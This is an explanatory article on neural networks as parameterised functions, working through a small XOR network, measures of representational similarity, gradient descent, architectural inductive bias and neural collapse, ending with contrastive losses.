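# Neural networks as functions with fitted parameters, and how they capture similarity in data

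## What a neural network is and how it is fitted to data

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the output through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The parameters determine which function this sequence computes, and a procedure called training sets them from examples. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots are all neural networks, and the large ones have many billions of parameters.

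Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, trace the term "neural network" to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron of 1943, a simplified model of the brain cell as a logical computing element. They add that modern language processing no longer draws on these early biological ideas.

People use neural networks where they can collect examples of right answers but cannot write down the rule that produces them. According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the designer only has to find a suitable family of functions and can leave the exact function to training. Besides producing the right outputs, the fitted parameters determine which inputs the network treats as alike, something no one specifies in advance.

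### Architecture, parameters and activations

The usual notation for a network is f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for all the parameters, and f is the formula that combines them. Newcomers often confuse these three things.

The architecture is the formula itself, which specifies the layers, their sizes, how they connect and which nonlinear step they use. A designer chooses it before training starts. The parameters are the numbers in the formula that training changes. They stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the intermediate results the formula produces between an input and its output, and the computer calculates them afresh for every input. When a chatbot gives different replies to two wordings of a question, it uses the same parameters but computes different activations for each wording.

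A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs and do their calculations side by side. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, a weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

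ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. The bias shifts the point at which a unit begins to respond: a unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero until x passes 1. Layers between the input and the output go by the name of hidden layers, because the training examples give target values for the output and none for them. A network with one hidden layer and a single output number has the form

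h = ReLU(Wx + b)
y = v·h + c

where W is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit, b lists the hidden biases, v lists the weights from the hidden units to the output, and c is the output bias. All the numbers in W, b, v and c together make up θ. Without the ReLU the two lines would collapse into one weighted sum, and the extra layer would add nothing to what the formula can express.

### A network for "exactly one of two inputs is on"

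The smallest instructive case is the logical function XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and returns 1 when exactly one of them is on. The following network, called network A from here on, computes it:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2h2

Kang, in lecture notes also titled *Deep Feedforward Networks*, teaches the subject with a two-unit network of this form. It has nine parameters, although the short formulas hide some of them. Each hidden unit has two weights, all equal to 1, which makes four. The hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. The four possible inputs give these results:

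| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Unit h1 equals the number of inputs that are on. Unit h2 is zero unless both inputs are on. The output is h1, minus 2 when h2 is nonzero, so the output is zero when both inputs are on.

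Small changes to the parameters make the same architecture compute a different function. If the output weight on h2 is −1 instead of −2, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or". If the output weights are 0 and 1, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 1, which is "and". The formula f is the same in all three cases and only θ differs, so the architecture alone does not determine what a network computes.

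### Representations and similarity

An input's representation in a layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for it. Network A has two hidden units, so each hidden representation is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point in a plane. The hidden layer maps the input (0, 0) to the point (0, 0) and the input (1, 1) to the point (2, 1). It maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, (1, 0).

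Once inputs are points, "similar" can have an exact meaning. Three measures are in common use. For two points p = (p1, p2) and q = (q1, q2):

- The distance is the length of the straight line between them, √((p1 − q1)² + (p2 − q2)²). A small distance means high similarity.
- The dot product is p·q = p1q1 + p2q2. It is large when the points lie in the same direction from the origin and far out.
- The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of p and q, where the length of a point is its distance from the origin. It depends on direction alone and runs from −1 to 1.

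All three also work for layers with thousands of units, where the sum has more than two terms. Applied to network A, they give the following figures. The input (1, 0) has the same values as (0, 1) in the last two rows.

| Pair of inputs | Distance as inputs | Distance in hidden layer | Dot product in hidden layer | Cosine in hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
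| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0 | undefined |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie at opposite corners of a square, √2 apart, and their dot product and cosine are both zero. The hidden layer maps them to the same point. The output depends on the input only through the hidden layer, so no choice of output weights could give the two inputs different answers. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) describes the first layer of an XOR network as a change of coordinates that maps the four input points to three by merging the two whose answer is 1.

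The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) also share an answer and start √2 apart, but the hidden layer moves them further apart, to √5, so it does not simply group inputs by their answers. The output weights then give both inputs an output of zero.

The choice of measure also matters. By dot product, (0, 1) is more similar to (1, 1), at 2, than to (1, 0), at 1, even though (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same representation. This happens because the dot product grows with length, and (1, 1) has the longest representation of the four. The cosine corrects the order by removing the effect of length, but it is undefined for (0, 0), whose representation is at the origin and so has no direction. Researchers still use the dot product. For example, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe the geometry of a hidden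 layer by the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs.

These similarities depend on the parameters. Suppose the first hidden unit has weights 1 and 0, the second has weights 0 and 1, and both biases are zero. The hidden layer then copies each of the four XOR inputs, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) are √2 apart again. For the same architecture, the four weights and two biases determine whether the two inputs count as alike.

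Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, made the idea central to early work on training networks. *Learning Internal Representations*, the book chapter on the same work, presents the hidden units as a recoding of the input. It argues that, with enough hidden units, there is always some recoding in which the similarities between patterns support whatever mapping the task requires. Its example is also XOR, where adding a feature that detects when both inputs are on (h2 in network A) changes which patterns are similar.

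### How training finds the parameters

A person chose the nine values in network A by hand. That is feasible for XOR and hopeless for photographs, so in practice training has to find such values from examples. The training data consist of inputs x₁, …, xₙ paired with target outputs t₁, …, tₙ. A loss turns the mismatch between the network's outputs and the targets into one number. A simple loss is the mean squared error,

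L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − tᵢ)²

which is zero when every output equals its target. The data stay fixed during training, so the loss is a function of the parameters alone, and one can picture it as a landscape with a height for every setting of θ. Training looks for low ground.

Gradient descent does so in small steps. The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter against its entry lowers the loss fastest:

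θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the step. The standard method for computing the gradient efficiently in a network with several layers is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between actual and desired output.

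To work through one step, we can set network A's output weight on h2 to −1, so that the network computes "or". The output is then wrong only for the input (1, 1), where it is 1 instead of 0, so the loss is 1/4. The gradient's entry for this weight is (1/4) × 2 × error × h2 = (1/4) × 2 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.05, and the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.95. If the other eight parameters stayed fixed, each further step would remove 5 per cent of the remaining error, and after 90 steps the weight would be within 0.01 of −2, its original value in network A.

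Real training changes all nine parameters at once. With the same starting values and learning rate, one full step lowers the output for (1, 1) from 1 to about 0.41 and the loss from 0.25 to about 0.10. It also lowers the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which were correct, from 1 to about 0.66. The inputs share their parameters, so correcting the output for one input changes the outputs for the others, and later steps have to undo the errors this introduces.

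Training normally starts from random parameter values, far from any solution. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained a nine-parameter XOR network this way. Their network uses the sigmoid instead of ReLU and also applies it to the output. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They drew the initial parameters at random between 0 and 0.1 and used a learning rate of 0.1. At first the network returned about 0.5 for every input, which gives a loss of 0.25. The loss stayed near that value for about 70,000 rounds of training, then dropped sharply. The parameters kept changing even after the outputs were right, because a sigmoid output can approach 0 or 1 but never reach it, so the loss could always fall a little further.

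The run ended with weights of −6.05 and −6.05 into the first hidden unit, −4.23 and −4.24 into the second, hidden biases of 2.36 and 6.29, output weights of −8.68 and 8.46, and an output bias of −3.94. None of these numbers resembles those of network A, but this network also gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) nearly the same hidden values, about (0.02, 0.89). It maps (0, 0) to (0.91, 1.00) and (1, 1) to (0.00, 0.10). The loss depends only on the outputs, so gradient descent merged the two inputs as a by-product of getting the outputs right. Another of the parameter sets that Yang and colleagues list also gets the outputs right but keeps the two inputs apart.

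Gradient descent can also fail. Yang and colleagues held seven parameters at their solution values, let the other two move from various starting points, and found that some paths ended in a dip in the loss landscape, separated from the solution by a barrier. Two of the starting points differed by 2 in a single weight. The network reached the solution quickly from one, but from the other it was still stuck at a loss just under 0.5 after millions of steps.

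Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR from different random starts, with inputs coded as −1 and +1, a different loss and a faster variant of gradient descent called Adam. Of these, 296 got below their very strict loss threshold of 10⁻¹². They grouped the successful networks by their parameters into six types and wrote down a simplified representative of each. One type, with 34 networks, is network A in other units. Recoding its inputs as 0 and 1 turns its representative's hidden units into √2·h1 and √2·h2, and its output into √2·y − 1/√2, which is positive where XOR is 1 and negative where it is 0. The trained networks had larger output weights than the representative, but about one successful run in nine still found, from examples alone, the solution that a person would write by hand.

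### Fit, and what lies beyond it

A low loss on the training data shows only that the network fits those examples. A table that stored the examples would fit them equally well but be useless for any other input. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the trained network's errors on this test data. XOR is too small for this, because its truth table has four rows and training uses all of them. Yang and colleagues note that one cannot check their network's performance on data outside its training. The network's formula still gives an output for other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5).

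All of this is open to inspection in a way that the workings of a brain are not. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and activation. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex. Nine numbers are enough to see why network A merges two of its inputs. A list of several billion numbers is just as complete, but it gives a reader almost no idea which inputs the network treats as alike or what it will do with a new one.

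Before training a network, a person chooses its formula and a training signal, both of which affect which solutions gradient descent is likely to reach. After training, they test the network on inputs it was not fitted to, measure the similarities in its hidden layers, and judge how far the results support a claim about what it has learned.

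## Choosing the architecture

An architecture fixes a set of functions, one for each setting of θ, and training can only pick a function from that set. A network with no hidden layer computes y = w1x1 + w2x2 + c. Its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2c, and so do its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no parameters work, and more data or longer training would not help. One hidden ReLU unit is still too few, but with two, as in network A, the set contains XOR.

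The architecture also affects which function training finds in the set. Usually many settings of θ fit the examples equally well but give different outputs for other inputs. A learning method's tendency to arrive at some of these functions rather than others is its inductive bias.

### What one hidden layer can approximate

A network with a single hidden layer can closely approximate any continuous function if it has enough hidden units. Several researchers proved versions of this universal approximation theorem around 1990, each for particular activation functions (the nonlinear step in a unit). *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) gives the general condition, which is that the activation function must not be a polynomial.

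Let σ be an activation function that stays bounded on every finite interval and whose discontinuities, together with their limit points, have total length zero. ReLU, the sigmoid and step functions all qualify. Take any continuous function g of n inputs, any closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any error ε > 0. If σ is not a polynomial, there are a number k of hidden units and parameters vⱼ, wⱼ, bⱼ such that

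|g(x) − Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε for every x in K,

where j runs from 1 to k. If σ is a polynomial, this fails for some g. (Here σ counts as a polynomial even if it differs from one on a set of length zero.)

Polynomials fail as activation functions. If σ(z) = z², every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the input, and a weighted sum of quadratics is at most quadratic, no matter how many units are added. On the interval from −1 to 1, every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 1/4 at some point.

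The proof in the other direction is short when σ is smooth and there is one input. The difference between two units with the same bias and nearly equal weights, divided by the gap between the weights, approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w as the gap shrinks. That derivative is xσ′(wx + b), which at w = 0 is x times a constant. Differentiating k times and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ times a constant, and because σ is not a polynomial, some bias b makes that constant nonzero. Weighted sums of hidden units can therefore approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function on a closed interval.

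The biases are essential. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(z) = sin(z) without a bias. Every function sin(wx) changes sign when x does, so no sum of them can closely approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias of π/2 solves this, since sin(x + π/2) = cos(x).

### What the theorem leaves open

A ReLU network that approximates x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the limits of the theorem. The network has ten hidden units, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.1), …, ReLU(x − 0.9), with an output weight of 0.1 on the first and 0.2 on each of the others. Its output consists of ten straight segments that match x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the largest error between those points is 0.0025.

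The theorem covers only the region K, here the interval, and the network does not follow x² outside it. After x = 1 the network continues as a straight line, so it returns 2.9 at x = 2, where the square is 4, and 18.1 at x = 10, where the square is 100.

An architecture that can approximate any continuous function can also approximate functions that pass through every training example but are wrong between them. Suppose the examples are the eleven points where the network touches x². One more hidden unit, ReLU(x − 0.45), and suitable changes to two output weights add a spike that is zero at all eleven points and 50 high at x = 0.45. The network with the spike still fits the examples perfectly.

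The theorem doesn't give a usable network size either. Ten units are plenty to approximate x², but the same method on many inputs needs a grid, and a grid with ten points along each of 784 pixel inputs has 10⁷⁸⁴ points. Some classes of functions need far fewer units, and practical networks depend on the target function belonging to one of these classes.

Finally, the theorem proves that the parameters exist but gives no way to find them. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". Even for XOR, most of Theiss and colleagues' training runs failed to get below their loss threshold.

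### Why no learner is good at everything

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method can fill the gaps between examples correctly whatever the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a small case. Every input has three on/off features, which makes eight possible inputs. Each input has one of two labels, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them all. A learner sees six inputs with their labels and has to guess the labels of the other two.

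Four of the 256 labellings agree with the six known labels, one for each possible pair of labels on the two unseen inputs. Whatever the learner guesses for those inputs, both guesses are right under one of the four labellings, one guess is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last. Every learner's average error on the unseen inputs is therefore 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

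Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. Loosely, when any two learning algorithms are compared on unseen inputs, each has the lower error for equally many targets. This applies even to cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out examples, and "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst. The result holds when each answer is counted as right or wrong, but Wolpert notes that squared error allows some distinctions between algorithms. In the example above, where the targets are 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives an average of 0.5.

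The obvious objection to the theorem is that it averages over all labellings as if they were equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, the training data carry no evidence about the remaining labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise object that assuming a uniform distribution in effect assumes that learning is impossible. They still accept the more modest conclusion that any procedure that goes from data alone to an answer must have an inductive bias. But they argue that many standard methods also take a model as input, and that we can fairly expect a method to do well only relative to that model. For a neural network, the architecture is a large part of the model.

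Real data are also very unlike a random labelling. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. At most about one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary image and table datasets by far more than would be likely if the labels were random. Simon and colleagues list regularities that recur across kinds of data. Images and sounds have similar power-law spectra, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both images and text contain large units made of smaller ones. An architecture succeeds because its bias suits this kind of structure.

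### Similarity built into the formula

Convolutional networks have the best-known built-in bias. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every position. A 3×3 patch needs ten parameters, nine weights and a bias term. If a 28×28 image is padded with a border of zeros, the patch can be centred on each of the 784 pixels, so the output is another 28×28 grid, called a channel. A layer with 16 output channels has 160 parameters, ten for each channel.

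In a fully connected layer, every output has its own bias and its own weight for every pixel, so producing the same 16 × 784 = 12,544 outputs takes 12,544 × (784 + 1) = 9,847,040 parameters. The layer can compute everything the convolution can, because a convolution is a fully connected layer with most weights fixed at zero and the rest copied from each filter's nine weights.

A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the convolution multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 1, the pixel itself by 2 and its right neighbour by 3, then adds the products.

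| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 3 2 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 2 1 0 |

If the bright pixel moves three places to the right, so does the response. This property, called translation equivariance, holds for any weights, except where a pattern runs off the edge of the image.

A fully connected layer has separate weights for pixel 3 and pixel 6. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies, so training on the first image, where pixel 6 is zero, leaves every weight from pixel 6 unchanged. The layer can learn the shifted response only from examples in which pixel 6 is bright. The convolution uses the same weights at every position, so one example adjusts them for all positions.

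Many image classifiers then add up or average each channel over all positions. Here both rows then give 6, so the two inputs have the same representation even though their dot product is zero. Network A merges (0, 1) and (1, 0) because of its parameter values, but here the merging is built into the formula and would happen with any weights, so training can't change it. This is a great help when the task is to recognise the pattern anywhere in the image, but no choice of parameters will work if the task is to say which half of the image the pattern is in.

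### When the choice matters less than expected

Despite these strong biases, differences between architectures have been small in practice for large image networks. The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on, by amounts that depend on the image and the trained parameters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets, a standard convolutional family, for the same performance. Many researchers concluded that weaker built-in assumptions work better once there is enough data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) disputed this with a carefully designed convolutional network that performed as well as or better than transformers of similar size.

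For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, and compared the results with published figures for transformers. The compute figures are for the first stage of training, in core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Smith and colleagues estimated the compute figures for the transformers.

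| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Compute (core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is inexact because the transformers were trained on a different version of the image collection, using other researchers' training recipes, and the NFNets were designed to run fast on this chip. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a large advantage for either type. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most, provided the architecture is expressive enough and stable to train.

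Two networks with equal accuracy can still be different functions, since they could make mistakes on different photographs. Diffusion models allow a closer comparison. A diffusion model contains a network trained to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If these steps add no further randomness, the whole model is a function from noise to images, so we can give two models the same noise and compare the images they produce.

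*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Some used U-Nets, a largely convolutional design, and one used a transformer. For each pair of models, the researchers used 10,000 noise samples to estimate how often the two images generated from the same noise were similar enough to pass a strict threshold on a copy-detection measure. Even for the least similar pair of models, the images passed 70 per cent of the time.

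Such agreement is unsurprising when there is very little training data. The noise-removing function with the lowest loss depends only on the training images, and large models come close to it, so they reproduce those images. But Zhang and colleagues also found agreement with large datasets, where the models produce new images. They think the models all learn the distribution that the training images came from. Two other families of image generators, GANs and VAEs, showed no such agreement.

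Later work traces part of the effect to the data. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares models trained on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face images. A U-Net, a transformer and even a linear noise remover produced visibly similar faces from the same noise. A linear function can use only the average image and the correlations between pixels, so these statistics must account for much of the resemblance.

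Another part comes from a shared bias toward local computation. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) predicts individual outputs of convolutional models from the training images and two assumptions, that the network uses only local patches and that it is translation equivariant. A transformer's formula does not impose locality, but *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found evidence of a local bias across image diffusion models generally. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), transformers also resembled a local model early in training, but on CIFAR-10 they took about 30 passes through the data to resemble it most closely, compared with 10 for U-Nets.

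This agreement weakened when Zhang and colleagues used their models to fill in missing parts of images. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but the two types agreed much less with each other. They suspect that this task gives the networks inputs unlike those in training. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that even slight variants of the U-Net, trained on the same 1,000 face images and given the same noise, produced different distributions of images. The experiments where architectures agreed used far more images, so plausibly the architecture has more influence on the output when there is less training data. But the datasets and the variants also differed between the experiments, so the comparison does not settle this.

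### How a poor choice shows itself

If no function in the set is close to the target, the training loss stays high however many examples there are. The network that adds up its channels would fail to tell left from right for this reason. A small network may fail for the same reason, but a high loss can also mean that gradient descent got stuck, so it is worth trying other starting points before changing the formula.

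More often, the architecture can express the target but has an unhelpful bias, which shows up mainly as a need for more data. A fully connected layer may need examples of a pattern at each of hundreds of positions before it responds correctly everywhere. The training loss doesn't reveal this problem, because large networks can reach a low loss even on random labels. To detect it, one has to train each candidate architecture on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and compare the errors on held-out data. If the gap between candidates closes as the data grow, the added examples are compensating for structure missing from the weaker architecture.

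Choosing by held-out error, which is called cross-validation, works well on real data. Goldblum and colleagues found that picking the best of a large number of learning methods this way caused little overfitting, and that the gain in accuracy soon outweighed any loss from the selection. Wolpert showed, however, that averaged over all possible targets, cross-validation is no better than choosing the method with the highest held-out error.

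## Choosing the training signal

A red car is the same colour as a red flower and the same kind of object as a blue car. The pixels alone do not determine which similarity matters. That depends partly on the architecture, since a convolutional network, for example, treats a pattern and its shifted copies as similar. Much of the rest depends on the training signal, which is whatever the loss compares the network's outputs with, such as a class label for each image, a set of pairs marked as matching, or the words that appear near a given word in a text.

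### Why counting shared properties is not enough

A natural way to measure similarity is to count the properties two objects share. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if all properties count equally, this count is the same for every pair of distinct objects. The result is called the "ugly duckling theorem", after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this measure a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

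The proof treats a property as the set of objects that have it. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, can form eight sets: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. Every pair shares two properties. The two swans share {A, B} and {A, B, D}, swan A and the duckling share {A, D} and {A, B, D}, and swan B and the duckling share {B, D} and {A, B, D}. With n objects, a set that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

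For the four XOR inputs, the similarity ranking depends on which properties count. If the only properties are "x1 is on" and "x2 is on", then (0, 1) shares one property with (1, 1) and none with (1, 0). If "exactly one input is on" is added, (0, 1) also shares one property with (1, 0). If each of the 16 possible sets of inputs counts as a property, every pair shares four properties, so all pairs are equally similar.

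Combining ordinary properties with "and", "or" and "not" can produce a property nobody would use to describe birds, such as "is swan A or the duckling". Leaving that property out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. With unequal weights, similarities can differ. If {A, B} has weight 3 and every other set has weight 1, the two swans score 4 and the other pairs each score 2. The no-free-lunch theorems make a similar assumption of equal weights for labellings.

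Some weightings are still better than others for a given purpose. If the aim is to sort animals by species, stripes should count for little, since otherwise a zebra could end up closer to a barber's pole than to a horse. The choice of training signal specifies the purpose, and training then finds weights that suit it.

### Class labels and neural collapse

The most common signal for images is a class label. A classifier's last hidden layer computes a representation h, and the output layer turns h into a score for each class, z_c = w_c·h + b_c. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

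p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. As with a sigmoid output, the loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied the last hidden layer during this late stage. They trained 480 networks across three convolutional architectures and seven image collections, and in all of them found a pattern they named neural collapse. The representations of all training images in a class converge towards their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all the representations, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The output weights w_c come to point in the same directions as the class means,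 and the network eventually assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's representation.

The resulting shape is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Its angles follow from a short calculation. When the C classes are equally large, their means, measured from the overall average, add up to zero. If we rescale each mean to length 1 and every pair has cosine q, the squared length of the sum is C + C(C − 1)q. Setting this to zero gives

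q = −1/(C − 1)

The cosine is −1/2 (120 degrees) for three classes and −1/9 (about 96 degrees) for ten. These are the largest angles that all pairs can have at once, because a lower common cosine would make the squared length of the sum of the vectors negative.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, among them cat, dog and truck. In a fully collapsed network, the cat mean has cosine −1/9 with both the dog mean and the truck mean. The class means in this layer therefore no longer show which classes resemble each other. They have the same geometry as the labels, which never contained that information. As targets, the ten labels are the lists (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and if we subtract their average, any two of them also have cosine −1/9.

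### When collapse happens

Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for each class. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing well after training accuracy was nearly perfect, and measured the representations of the training images. Such networks approach collapse as a limit, and in practice the measures of collapse level off at small values above zero.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects whether neural collapse occurs. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared six optimisers in more than 3,900 training runs. They found that, at realistic training lengths, collapse needs weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and depends on how the optimiser applies it. Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales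 each entry by its typical size, while its variant AdamW shrinks the parameters separately. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, but those trained with AdamW did not.

Their explanation concerns the sum of the class weights w_c, which is zero in a collapsed network because the class weights are proportional to the class means. Under cross-entropy, the gradient entries for the class scores always sum to zero. If a network with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.4 and 0.2, the entries are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under plain gradient descent, therefore, only weight decay changes the sum of the class weights, shrinking it by the same factor at every step.

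Now suppose the optimiser keeps only the sign of each entry, as Adam does when its averaging is turned off. The entries become −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the sum of the weights can grow. Zhao and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that if weight decay is part of the gradient, the sum first grows and then shrinks, reaching zero as the learning rate does. If weight decay is applied separately, as in AdamW, the sum settles at a value above zero.

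The table gives their final measurements for one small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. Lower values mean stronger collapse. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small batches of examples.

| Optimiser | Spread within classes | Deviation of class means from a simplex | Size of summed class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
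| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 5.33 |

All three networks reached almost zero training error. AdamW pulled the images of each class together, reducing their spread by 97 per cent from its starting value, but left the class means further from a simplex. In another comparison, two runs that differed only in momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next, reached almost the same training loss but had clearly different collapse measures. So the label and the loss do not fully determine the geometry, even when networks fit the data equally well.

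### What remains after collapse

Most proofs of neural collapse assume that training can place each image's representation anywhere. The loss then doesn't depend on the images, and only the labels affect the result. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether only the labels matter in real networks. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five by pairing them more or less arbitrarily: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. Then they trained a ResNet on the five merged labels until it classified all the training images correctly.

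By the usual measures, the last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers used a clustering method to split each of the five clusters in two, treated the ten parts as labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the representations. The classifier reached over 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten-class test, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

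No training label separated airplanes from dogs, so this distinction must come from the images and how the architecture and gradient descent handle them. Unlike network A, which merged (0, 1) and (1, 0) completely, this network merged airplanes and dogs only partly. The gap between them is small compared with the gaps between the five clusters but large enough to detect, so whether they count as alike depends on the scale of comparison.

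In the opposite experiment, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu split each of the ten original classes into two at random, so the two halves of a class had different labels but no systematic visible difference. The representations first formed ten clusters and later 20, one for each label. The network separated images of the same kind because the loss depended on labels that put them in different classes.

All of this concerns training images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu describe a disagreement about new images. One group of researchers concluded that collapse occurs only on the training set, while another found that it extends to test images and even to new classes.

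### Matched pairs

Labels are expensive, and a network can learn from pairs instead. A contrastive loss compares an input with a partner that should count as similar and with several others that should not. If s⁺ is the similarity between the input's representation and its partner's, and s₁, …, s_K are its similarities to the K others, a common form is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

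The similarities are usually cosines, and the temperature, τ (tau), sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between them. The formula is cross-entropy with the partner in place of the correct class. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity to the partner or lowering the similarity to the others.

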